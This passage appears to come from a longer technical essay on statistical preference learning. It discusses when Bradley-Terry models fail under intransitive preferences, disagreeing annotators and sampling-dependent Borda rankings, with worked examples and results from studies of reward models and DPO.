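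James-Stein shrinkage is now also possible, because a hundred options have 4,851 independent cycles. An analyst can keep the Bradley-Terry part of the estimated log-odds and shrink only the cyclic part towards zero. In the example, this keeps about a fifth of the observed cyclic part and lowers the total squared error to 22% of the saturated model's, which is also below the Bradley-Terry model's. If the preferences had no cycles, the total would be 101 units of $4/n$, compared with 99 for Bradley-Terry and 4,950 for the saturated model. In the large-sample approximation, this estimator has a smaller total squared error than the saturated model whatever the true cycles are, although the error for a particular pair may be larger.

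A small departure from the model can affect rankings as well as log-odds estimates. Makur and Singh show that departures of order $1/\sqrt M$ are enough to make the ranking by spectral scores differ from the ranking by Borda count. Maximum likelihood avoids this disagreement when annotators compare all pairs equally often.

None of these checks is possible for a typical reward data set, because each answer appears in only one comparison. No three answers are compared in a loop, so there is no observed cycle to test or shrink. If each answer had its own free score, the scores could fit any pair probabilities, so the data would contain no evidence about whether log-odds add.

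### Two kinds of limit

In the saturated model, the Bradley-Terry estimate behaves like Hotelling's constant. It fixes $k$ at zero regardless of the data, so its variance is below the saturated bound if $k$ is zero, and it is inconsistent otherwise. Like Hodges' refinement, first running a consistent test of whether $k$ is zero restores consistency but makes the estimate perform badly for some nonzero values of $k$ near zero.

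More data affects the two estimators differently. The table shows their squared errors for $\lambda_{AB}$ when the cycle stays fixed at $k=0.2$, again as multiples of the saturated model's.

| Judgments per pair | Bradley-Terry | BIC, then estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3,000 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 30,000 | 34 | 1.0 |

Superefficiency limits what we can claim when the model is correct. The estimators we compare can then all estimate the right quantity, and the claim that maximum likelihood is best is true once we restrict it to regular estimators or to the local worst case. For any fixed true parameter value, the extra error from a Hodges-type estimator eventually disappears as the sample grows (see the last column).

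Misspecification changes the value that the estimate converges to. With $k=0.2$, the Bradley-Terry estimate converges to a log-odds that is wrong by 0.067, whatever conditions are placed on the competing estimators. This error is harmless at 300 judgments per pair only because the random error is larger.

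## Intransitive preferences

For three options, the Bradley-Terry model is correct exactly when the cycle sum $k$ is zero. At least four different situations make $k$ nonzero. Two of them involve no preference cycle, so a nonzero $k$ does not imply intransitivity.

### Four ways for log-odds not to add

A single person's choices can form a cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagined an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. When two applicants' scores differ by three points or less, the employer picks the more experienced one. Suppose applicant 2 scores two points higher than applicant 1 but has less experience, and applicant 3 scores two points higher than applicant 2 but has less experience still. The employer then prefers 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 for their experience, but prefers 3 to 1 for intelligence because their scores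 differ by four points.

A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle even when no member's preferences do. If three people rank the options 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, two of the three prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

Preferences without cycles can still violate strong stochastic transitivity. If people usually prefer 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, this condition requires $p_{13}$ to be at least as large as both $p_{12}$ and $p_{23}$. A model always satisfies it if each option has one score, whatever the opponent, and the preference probability is an increasing function of the score difference. Suppose answer 1 is answer 2 with a mistake corrected, and answer 3 takes a different approach. People might prefer answer 1 to answer 2 90% of the time, while comparisons with answer 3 are mostly a matter of taste, with answer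 1 preferred to it 60% of the time and answer 2 55%. The majority ranking is 1, 2, 3, but $p_{13}$ is 0.6, far below the 0.9 that the condition requires. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) lists two weaker conditions, and this example meets both. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires $p_{13}$ to be at least the smaller of $p_{12}$ and $p_{23}$, and weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it be at least one half.

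Finally, the logistic curve may be the wrong one. If judges' errors are normal and neighbouring options are one unit apart, judges prefer the higher-scored option with probability 0.841 for neighbours and 0.977 for options 1 and 3. The Bradley-Terry model would predict 0.966 for options 1 and 3 from the neighbours' probabilities. Each option still has a single score, and a normal curve in place of the logistic one would fit all the probabilities exactly.

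| Example | 1 over 2 | 2 over 3 | 1 over 3 | Cycle sum $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer | 1 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| Three consistent people | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| The corrected answer | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.99 |
| Normal errors | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 | −0.42 |

The corrected answer has almost the same $k$ as Condorcet's three people, but its majority preferences contain no cycle and give a clear ranking. Maximum likelihood still does not recover that ranking. Under equal sampling, option 2 has 0.65 expected wins and option 3 has 0.85, so the fitted scores put option 3 above option 2, even though the majority prefers option 2.

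### The score part and the cyclic component

We can separate what scores can reproduce from what they cannot. Let $\lambda_{ij}$ be the true log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$, with $\lambda_{ii}=0$, and let there be $M$ options. Define

$$s_i=\frac1M\sum_{j}\lambda_{ij},\qquad c_{ij}=\lambda_{ij}-(s_i-s_j).$$

An option's score is its average log-odds, and $c_{ij}$ is the cyclic component. For every option the $c_{ij}$ sum to zero, so the cyclic component gives no option an overall advantage. The score differences and the cyclic component are orthogonal, so the sum of the squared log-odds over all pairs equals the sum of the squared score differences plus the sum of the squared $c_{ij}$. This split is called a combinatorial Hodge decomposition. With three options, the cyclic component is $k/3$ on each step around the cycle. With more options, it is a combination of such three-option cycles.

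If annotators compare only some pairs, the observed log-odds can have a further part. For example, if they compare four options in a ring, with no comparisons across it, the options form a loop but no triangle, and the log-odds around that loop may not sum to zero. Okahara and colleagues avoid this by modelling the log-odds of every pair, including pairs that no one has compared.

A cyclic component need not produce a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, show this for real-valued comparisons, and the same algebra works for log-odds. Let neighbouring options differ by $\alpha$ in score, and let a cyclic component $\beta\ge0$ favour 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1. The log-odds are then

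$$\lambda_{12}=\lambda_{23}=\alpha+\beta,\qquad \lambda_{13}=2\alpha-\beta.$$

The Bradley-Terry model holds only if $\beta=0$. Strong stochastic transitivity holds until $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha/2$, and a majority cycle appears only when $\beta$ exceeds $2\alpha$. So when options clearly differ in quality, even a substantial cyclic component does not change their ranking.

Maximum likelihood does not estimate the score part, even when annotators see all pairs equally often. The decomposition works on log-odds, whereas the likelihood equations match probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of log-odds. Okahara and colleagues point out that a balanced design recovers the score part for real-valued comparisons but not for binary ones. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, the gap between options 1 and 3 is 1.74 in the score part and 1.51 in the Bradley-Terry limit.

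Maximum likelihood and average log-odds can rank different options first. Suppose people prefer option 1 to option 2 with probability 0.6, option 1 to option 3 with probability 0.8, and option 2 to option 3 with probability 0.95. Maximum likelihood under equal sampling puts option 1 first because it has more expected wins than option 2 (1.40 against 1.35). Option 2 has the higher average log-odds because the logarithm gives extra weight to its lopsided win over option 3.

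### A cycle in which every step has probability 0.7

Suppose people prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each with probability 0.7. The log-odds are 0.85 at every step of the cycle, so $k=2.54$ and the score part is zero. The three options have identical roles, so there is no reason to rank one above another.

When each pair is sampled equally often, maximum likelihood also gives every option the same score. Each option has $0.7+0.3=1$ expected win in two comparisons, so equal scores solve the likelihood equations, and every fitted probability is one half.

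Suppose instead that half the comparisons are between 1 and 2, and a quarter go to each of the other pairs. By symmetry, option 3 lies halfway between the others. Writing $a=s_1-s_2$, the score equation for option 1 is

$$2\,\sigma(a)+\sigma(a/2)=2(0.7)+0.3=1.7,$$

which gives $a\approx0.32$. The fitted order is 1, 3, 2.

| Judgments on (1,2) : (2,3) : (3,1) | Fitted order | Gap between first and last |
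|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | all equal | 0 |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.32 |
| 1 : 2 : 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.32 |
| 1 : 1 : 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.32 |

The winner of the pair that annotators see most often is ranked first, and the loser of that pair is ranked last. In the second row, the fitted model favours 1 over 3 and 3 over 2, each with probability 0.54, but the true probabilities are 0.3, so it predicts the wrong favourite for two of the three pairs. With 10,000 judgments, the gap of 0.32 is about 13 standard errors, so an analyst could be very confident of a ranking that comes entirely from the sampling plan.

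Comparing the sandwich covariance with the model-based one would not reveal the problem under equal random sampling. The difference $(p-q)(1-2q)$ between the expected squared gradient and the curvature is zero for every pair, because every fitted probability $q$ is one half, so the two covariances coincide however many judgments the analyst collects. (If each pair received exactly the same number of judgments, the correct variance would use $0.7\times0.3=0.21$ instead of 0.25 and be 16% smaller, but the standard sandwich formula does not calculate that.)

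The cycle is easy to detect by other means. With 84 judgments on each pair, the estimate of $k$ has a standard error of 0.41, so the true value is about six standard errors from zero. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) uses the same idea to build tests for real-valued comparisons. The tests sum the squared differences between each pair's average and the fitted score difference. If the compared pairs form a tree, with no loops, these differences are all zero and there is nothing to detect. With many options, the tests' power depends on the average squared cyclic component multiplied by the number of options, so pooling across pairs can reveal cycles too small to matter for estimation.

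### Experiments on individual choice

Tversky set out to produce cycles rather than to measure how common they are. The main experiment used five gambles, a to e. From a to e, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. The cards showed the prize as a number but the probability only as a shaded part of a disc. People might therefore ignore the small difference in probability between adjacent gambles and choose the bigger prize, but choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart.

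Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern went on to the experiment. Each of them judged all ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, with irrelevant gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Adding the log-odds along this chain gives predicted odds of 385 to 1 for a over e, whereas the observed odds were about 1 to 6.

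Six of the eight participants showed majority cycles, and Tversky's likelihood-ratio test rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the 5% level for five. The effect depended on how the gambles were spaced. In a separate session with 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, compared with 6 when the differences in probability were larger and 8 when the differences in prizes were smaller.

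Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) object in *Transitivity of Preferences* both to Tversky's test and to what he inferred from it. The usual chi-square distribution does not apply when the null hypothesis consists of inequalities and the estimate lies on their boundary. They cite a 1985 reanalysis in which only one of the violations Tversky reported remained significant after the distribution was corrected.

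Their other objection, which would hold even with unlimited data, is that a majority cycle in one person's repeated choices may be Condorcet's paradox within that person. They describe an academic adviser who always meets a student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is nearest to that day's classroom. Because the classroom changes, the adviser prefers A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A, but has a consistent ranking every day.

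Such a mixture of rankings cannot produce every cycle. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "1 over 2", "2 over 3" and "3 over 1", so in a mixture their probabilities sum to at most 2. Since $p_{31}=1-p_{13}$, this is the triangle inequality

$$p_{12}+p_{23}-p_{13}\le 1.$$

A symmetric cycle reaches this limit when each probability is 2/3. The 0.7 cycle gives $0.7+0.7-0.3=1.1$, so no mixture of consistent rankings can produce it. The inequality can also fail when the majority preferences contain no cycle, as with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which give $0.9+0.9-0.7=1.1$. As *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes, neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the mixture model implies the other.

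For up to five options, the triangle inequalities are the only restrictions that a mixture of rankings places on forced choices. Regenwetter and colleagues used them to test three bodies of data:

| Data | Outside the inequalities | Significantly outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's 8 selected participants | 6 | 1 |
| 18 new participants, three sets of gambles each | 18 of 54 | 2 of 54, both from one person |
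| 107 data sets pooled across people | 12 | 4 |

The researchers did not screen the new participants, who judged each pair 20 times. One set of gambles used Tversky's prizes adjusted for inflation, another had equal expected values, and a third offered prizes such as coffee and film rentals. Tversky's participant who chose a over e 15% of the time violated six inequalities, but not significantly (p = 0.34).

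These results considerably weaken the evidence for cycles within individuals but do not rule them out. The researchers estimated an average power of 77% against alternatives drawn at random from outside the inequalities, many of which are far from any mixture of rankings. The 0.7 cycle, however, exceeds the limit by only 0.1, and with 20 judgments per pair the standard error of the left-hand side is about 0.18. A one-sided 5% test of that inequality alone would detect the cycle roughly one time in eight. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues, 2024) compares competing accounts of intransitive choices.

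The outcome of this dispute matters less for preference learning than it may seem. The adviser's preferences are always consistent, but the pooled choices have $k=2.08$, and the Bradley-Terry model fits them no better than if the adviser had been confused. Evidence that individuals have transitive preferences is therefore not evidence that log-odds add. Tversky's experiment is not good evidence about reward data either, because the gambles were designed to induce cycles and the participants were selected for showing them. Judgments of written answers may contain more cycles or fewer.

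### Language models' own choices

Researchers have also looked for intransitivity in the choices of language models. Such results matter when a developer uses a model as the judge, but they are not evidence about human annotators. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The prompts varied in wording, and each pair appeared in both orders.

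The test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. It ranks the items by Borda count and averages, over all triples, the amount by which $p_{ik}$ falls short of the larger of $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$. To estimate how large sampling noise alone would make this average, the researchers fitted an increasing curve that maps differences in Borda count to probabilities, then simulated choices from it. The curve need not be logistic, so the test does not reject merely because the logistic rule fails.

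The observed violations exceeded the simulated ones in nearly every case, and they persisted with wording and order fixed. Under that condition, the size of the excess varied widely. The median was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Both are statistically significant, but the second is far too small to matter for most purposes.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several consistent orderings. Their alternative to Bradley-Terry draws one of up to five sets of scores for each comparison and uses it to pick the winner, except that it occasionally chooses at random. They fitted it to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. In most cases it matched or beat a single set of scores. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

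If a mixture predicts better than a single score, that is evidence against a single score, but not evidence for every kind of cycle. Each set of scores satisfies the triangle inequality, and averaging preserves it, so the mixture cannot reproduce the 0.7 cycle either. The researchers add that correlated errors across items could look like several orderings, and their method does not distinguish between the two explanations.

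### Reward models that allow cycles

A network that reads two answers together can represent any pair probabilities, including cycles. But ranking $K$ candidates this way takes a number of evaluations that grows like $K^2$. The general preference model (GPM) avoids that cost by giving each answer $i$ a vector $v_i$ and setting

$$\lambda_{ij}=v_i^\top W v_j,\qquad W^\top=-W.$$

Swapping the answers changes the sign of the log-odds, as it must. For unit vectors in two dimensions, the log-odds equal a constant times the sine of the angle from $v_i$ to $v_j$. Three vectors 120 degrees apart, with a constant of about 0.98, reproduce the 0.7 cycle exactly.

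This flexibility has an odd gap. In two dimensions, no fourth answer can beat all three members of that cycle, because the three vectors would have to lie within the same half-circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions help with some cycles, but that no fixed number is enough for every cycle. Their own model adds an ordinary reward:

$$\lambda_{ij}=r_i-r_j+v_i^\top W v_j.$$

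An answer with a large enough reward can then beat every answer in a cycle. The two terms match the score part and the cyclic component only if the vectors average to zero. The model fixes the length of each vector but does not enforce the zero average, which is only assumed. If the average is not zero, some of what belongs in the reward can end up in the second term.

Huang and colleagues report a 1.23% gain over simpler alternatives on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, using Gemma-2B-it as the base model. This shows that the added term can be useful, but it is weak evidence that people's preferences cycle, because the benchmark checks whether a model rates designated good answers above bad ones, and such labels contain no cycles. The improvement could come from extra parameters or easier training.

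Chawla and colleagues' mixed results on held-out pairs are more direct evidence about prediction, but they concern language models' choices. Neither study shows that a cyclic model predicts held-out human votes substantially better than a single reward does.

A test can clearly reject the Bradley-Terry model even when dropping the model would improve prediction only slightly. Suppose three options form a cycle in which each step has probability 0.55. Knowing the cycle lowers the average negative log-likelihood of a new judgment from 0.693 to 0.688, or by 0.7%. With 10,000 judgments spread equally over the pairs, the likelihood-ratio statistic for testing the Bradley-Terry model would be about 100, against a 5% cutoff of 3.84. When the cyclic component is small, the gain in prediction grows with its square, so doubling the log-odds in the cycle would roughly quadruple the gain. With a probability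 of 0.7 at each step, knowing the cycle lowers the average negative log-likelihood by 12% and raises accuracy from 50% to 70%.

A cyclic component may not be detectable from held-out accuracy. If one answer is clearly better, adding a moderate cyclic component to the model changes the predicted probability but not the predicted winner. Accuracy would then not improve, even though there might be an error in the size of the reward difference, which the KL-penalised policy uses.

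Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure the departure by approximating a pairwise utility, such as the log-odds, with a function of one answer plus a function of the other. Their measure is the smallest maximum error that such an approximation can achieve. The error is zero under the Bradley-Terry model. For the 0.7 cycle among three equally likely answers, it is 0.85, the full magnitude of the log-odds. They prove that when the error is small, two methods that use pairwise utilities directly give nearly the same policy as a single reward equal to each answer's average utility. If the utility is the log-odds and the reference policy gives every answer equal probability, that reward is the score part of the decomposition, which need not equal the reward that maximum likelihood estimates.

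## Annotators who disagree

Annotators can each follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly while their pooled judgments do not. Suppose half of all annotators prefer option 1 to option 2 with odds of 9 to 1, and option 2 to option 3 with the same odds. The model then implies that they prefer option 1 to option 3 with odds of 81 to 1. The other half choose at random. A developer who pools the judgments sees the average of the two groups' choice probabilities.

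| Pair | Half with a preference | Half without | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

If log-odds add, the first two pooled probabilities imply 0.84 for the third, so the cycle sum $k$ is about 0.63. The model adds log-odds, but pooling averages probabilities, and the logistic function relating the two is nonlinear. Once an annotator is nearly certain, a stronger preference hardly changes the average.

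Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove in general that a mixture of Bradley-Terry annotators need not be Bradley-Terry. Their example has two equally common types with scores (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). There $k$ is only about 0.026, and the standard error of $\hat k$ would shrink to that size only after about 37,000 judgments per pair. Annotators can therefore disagree while a Bradley-Terry model still fits their pooled judgments well. Near zero, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12+z/4$, so when all preferences are weak, the pooled judgments nearly follow a Bradley-Terry model with the annotators' mean scores. The model fits poorly when preferences are both strong and opposed.

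### The Borda count theorem

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. The paper proves that when hidden context is present, maximum likelihood ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against alternatives drawn from a stated distribution.

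The proof needs a condition on the sampling plan: the developer draws both options of a pair independently from one distribution. Let $D_i$ be the probability of drawing option $i$. The pair $i,j$ then comes up in proportion to $D_iD_j$, and the population score equation for option $i$ is

$$\sum_{j\ne i}D_iD_j\,p_{ij}=\sum_{j\ne i}D_iD_j\,\sigma(s_i-s_j).$$

Divide by $D_i$, then add $D_i/2$ to both sides, which amounts to counting an option against itself as a coin flip. The left side becomes the Borda count $B_i$:

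$$B_i=\sum_jD_j\,p_{ij}=F(s_i),\qquad F(t)=\sum_jD_j\,\sigma(t-s_j).$$

Because $F$ is increasing and is the same for every option, an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher fitted score. The argument does not depend on where the $p_{ij}$ came from, so it applies to cycles and careless annotators as well as disagreement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues state the theorem for uniform sampling, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any $D$ and to DPO. For DPO, ranking answers by the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's probability gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. An answer can have the highest ratio and still be rare if the reference policy almost never gives it.

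Reward data meet the condition if the developer samples both answers from the same model. They fail it if one answer comes from an old model and the other from a new one, or if the sampling plan pairs options with similar ratings. Each option is then compared with a different mix of alternatives, so $F$ differs between options and the fitted order need not follow any Borda count. The theorem also assumes that each option's score can vary independently, which is only approximately true of a reward model with shared weights. The result still holds with a penalty on squared scores if sampling is uniform. If sampling is unequal, dividing by $D_i$ makes the penalty stronger for rarely sampled options, and the proof no longer works.

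### Two types and three responses

Shirali and colleagues show how much the order can depend on $D$. Two equally common types of user, A and B, rate three responses.

| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Applying the logistic curve to each type's reward differences and averaging gives the pair probabilities.

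| Pair | Type A | Type B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.993 | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.575 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.047 | 0.993 | 0.520 |

Let $e$ be the sampling share of response 3, with the rest split equally between responses 1 and 2. The difference between their Borda counts is

$$B_1-B_2=\tfrac{1-e}{2}\,(2p_{12}-1)+e\,(p_{13}-p_{23})\approx-0.0021\,(1-e)+0.0545\,e .$$

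Response 2 narrowly beats response 1, but response 1 does better against response 3 than response 2 does. Response 1's advantage outweighs response 2's once $e$ exceeds about 0.037.

| Share of response 3 | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5005 | 0.5014 | Response 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.5020 | 0.5018 | Response 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.5243 | 0.5075 | Response 1 |

Raising the share from 0.02 to 0.04 reverses the order of the first two responses, although nobody's rewards have changed and response 2 still has the higher mean. That reversal is between two responses that are almost tied. The last row is more worrying because, with equal sampling, response 1's fitted score is about 0.07 above response 2's, while its mean reward is 0.5 below.

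More data makes a developer who wants the mean reward more confident of the wrong answer. With 10,000 judgments per pair, each from a different person, the standard error of the fitted gap is 0.016, so the gap is about four standard errors above zero. With a million judgments per pair, it is about 41 standard errors above zero.

The cause is again the flat part of the logistic curve. Type B puts response 2 five points above response 3, which gives a 0.993 probability of preferring response 2. A lead of fifty points would raise that probability by less than 0.007. Shirali and colleagues also find that if both types judge more noisily, with every log-odds halved, response 2 returns to first place under equal sampling. The noisier judgments lie on a straighter part of the curve and so keep more information about the strength of each preference.

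In another of their examples, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest mean reward, but medium ones have the highest Borda count, by only 0.003.

### A survey and a chatbot data set

Shirali and colleagues looked for such reversals in real opinions, using surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers grouped them by party leaning and inferred each group's reward for an answer from the share of the group that chose it. With uniform sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest mean reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers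 was enough to change the Borda winner.

Changing the sampling distribution could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions and the top answer in 136. In most questions, however, the Borda count and the mean reward agreed, perhaps because the groups answered alike. The evidence is also indirect, because no respondent compared two answers and the pair probabilities come from a choice model. Someone who ticks "not at all likely" is also describing their own plans rather than ranking outcomes.

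Siththaranjan and colleagues studied preference labels made under conflicting instructions. In HH-RLHF, a public data set from Anthropic, annotators compared some chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that a prompt no longer revealed which criterion applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer. A reward model trained on helpfulness labels alone scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, one trained on harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. A developer who regards harmlessness as a requirement would not want the two criteria averaged, and collecting more of the same labels would not change the average.

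### What anonymous judgments leave open

When annotators split evenly between two answers, each may be choosing at random, half may always prefer one answer and half the other, or none may have a preference but must pick one anyway. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices determine the probability that one answer is chosen over the other, but not which of these explanations is correct. If two populations have the same probabilities for every pair, any test that uses such choices to tell them apart is wrong at least half the time on at least one of them.

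Pairwise choice probabilities also don't determine the mean reward difference, or even its sign. Suppose everyone's reward for option 2 is 0.24 higher than for option 1. People then choose option 2 with probability 0.56. Suppose instead that the reward for option 2 is 0.5 higher for 90% of people and 10.5 lower for the remaining 10%, who find it offensive. The probability is again 0.56, but the mean difference is −0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar proof for annotators who never make errors.

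Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous preference model by adding indifferent annotators to the population. For example, one can multiply the rewards of any group of annotators by 100, then add people whose rewards are all zero until the original group makes up 1% of the total. The mean rewards stay the same, but at least 99% of the judgments are now coin flips. With larger factors, an even smaller share of the judgments reflects any preference, so no fixed number of judgments is enough to recover the ranking by mean reward.

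The developer also cannot measure how much people disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without annotator information, no M-estimator consistently recovers the variance of reward differences between people. An M-estimator minimises a sum of losses, one for each observation, as maximum likelihood does. The expected loss depends only on the population's pair probabilities. If everyone prefers option 1 with probability 2/3, the variance is zero. If half do so with probability 0.97 and half with 0.37, the pooled probability is still 2/3, but the variance is 3.8. Other kinds of estimator also fail on this example, because the two populations generate data with the same distribution.

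Siththaranjan and colleagues nevertheless estimate a spread for each answer from anonymous data, using distributional reward models that output a range of utilities instead of a single number. In the jailbreak test, ranking answers by the bottom 1% of that range reduced one model's preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the method adds information missing from the data by assuming that utilities vary independently from one answer to another. That assumption is doubtful here, since someone who objects to one harmful answer probably objects to others. The spread seems useful as a warning sign, but it is not a consistent estimate of disagreement.

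Even when a Bradley-Terry model is correct, its scores may not reflect people's preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that a developer can make the model correct by drawing the "preferred" answers from one source and the "rejected" ones independently from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. The score measures which source the answer resembles more, so it reflects people's preferences only as far as the choice of sources does.

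### Judgments linked to one person

Recording which judgments come from the same person recovers some of what is missing. Suppose annotator $a$ prefers the first option with probability $P_a$ and judges the pair twice, independently. Code each judgment as 1 or 0. The probability that both are 1 is $P_a^2$, so over all annotators

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\mathbb E[P_a^2]-\big(\mathbb E[P_a]\big)^2=\operatorname{Var}(P_a).$$

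Saravanan and colleagues use this identity to separate lasting disagreement from noise. The identity means that the variance of $P_a$ is half the difference between the rate at which different people disagree and the rate at which people contradict themselves. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other about 27% of the time. If they had also contradicted themselves 27% of the time, all the disagreement would have been noise. If they had contradicted themselves only 15% of the time, the variance would be 0.06, and individual probabilities would typically differ from the average by about 0.24. People asked the same question twice may remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on synthetic data. They also show that letting annotators abstain reveals how many have no preference.

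Shirali and colleagues use linked judgments to correct the DPO loss. If $\bar\Delta$ is the mean reward difference and $V$ its variance between people, a Taylor expansion gives

$$p\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V,\qquad V\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(P_a)}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

The usual loss keeps only the first term. The correction works well when disagreement is mild but fails when disagreement is strong and matters most. For two equal groups with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.52, the true mean difference is 0.78. The corrected equation also gives 0.78, while the usual one gives 0.69. With probabilities of 0.97 and 0.37, the true mean difference is 1.41, but no positive $\bar\Delta$ solves the corrected equation.

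If one member of every type judges every pair, the mean reward difference can be recovered exactly by keeping only the unanimous judgments. With $T$ equally common types, the odds that all of them choose option 1, against all choosing option 2, are the product of the types' individual odds, so the log-odds are $T$ times the mean reward difference. In the earlier example, unanimous judgments favour response 2 over response 1 with probability 0.73, as the mean rewards imply, but the two types agree less than 1% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through the trained and reference policies must discard every disagreement. They suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results.

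In their test on HH-RLHF prompts, one simulated annotator type preferred long text, one short and one medium-length. Training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the mean reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers resampled the three judgments for each pair until all three matched, so a real project would need many more judgments to get the same number of labels.

Rankings of three or more answers also link an annotator's judgments. Suppose half of annotators rank three options 1-2-3 and half rank them 3-2-1. In every pair, each option is preferred half the time, as it would be if all six rankings were equally common. Only the full rankings show the two groups. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that pairwise data cannot identify hidden annotator types and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. *Open Problems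 in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with a related argument for ternary or richer feedback.

Splitting rankings into pairs loses little precision when the preference model is correct. But when annotators disagree, splitting also discards the evidence about who agrees with whom, unless the developer records which pairs came from the same ranking. Even complete rankings show only order, so the analyst still needs a model of annotators' errors to learn how strongly they feel.

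### The number of annotators

If annotators disagree, judgments by the same person are correlated, and the usual standard errors are too small. Suppose each annotator makes $m$ judgments, $N$ in total, and any two judgments by the same person have correlation $\rho$. The observed share of wins then has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. For repeated judgments of one pair, $\rho=\operatorname{Var}(P_a)/[p(1-p)]$, so we can estimate $\rho$ from the linked judgments above. The table uses $p=0.5$ and $\rho=0.05$, so most annotators' own probabilities lie between about 0.4 and 0.6.

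| Annotators | Judgments each | Total | Usual standard error | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0229 |
| 25 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0224 |
| 250 | 40 | 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0086 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

In the first row the design effect is about 21, so 10,000 judgments give about as much precision as 480 independent ones. Asking the same 25 people for ten times as many judgments barely reduces the variance, which cannot fall below $\operatorname{Var}(P_a)/25$. The developer needs more annotators to estimate the preferences of the population they represent more precisely. More judgments from each annotator are enough if the developer cares only about these 25 people.

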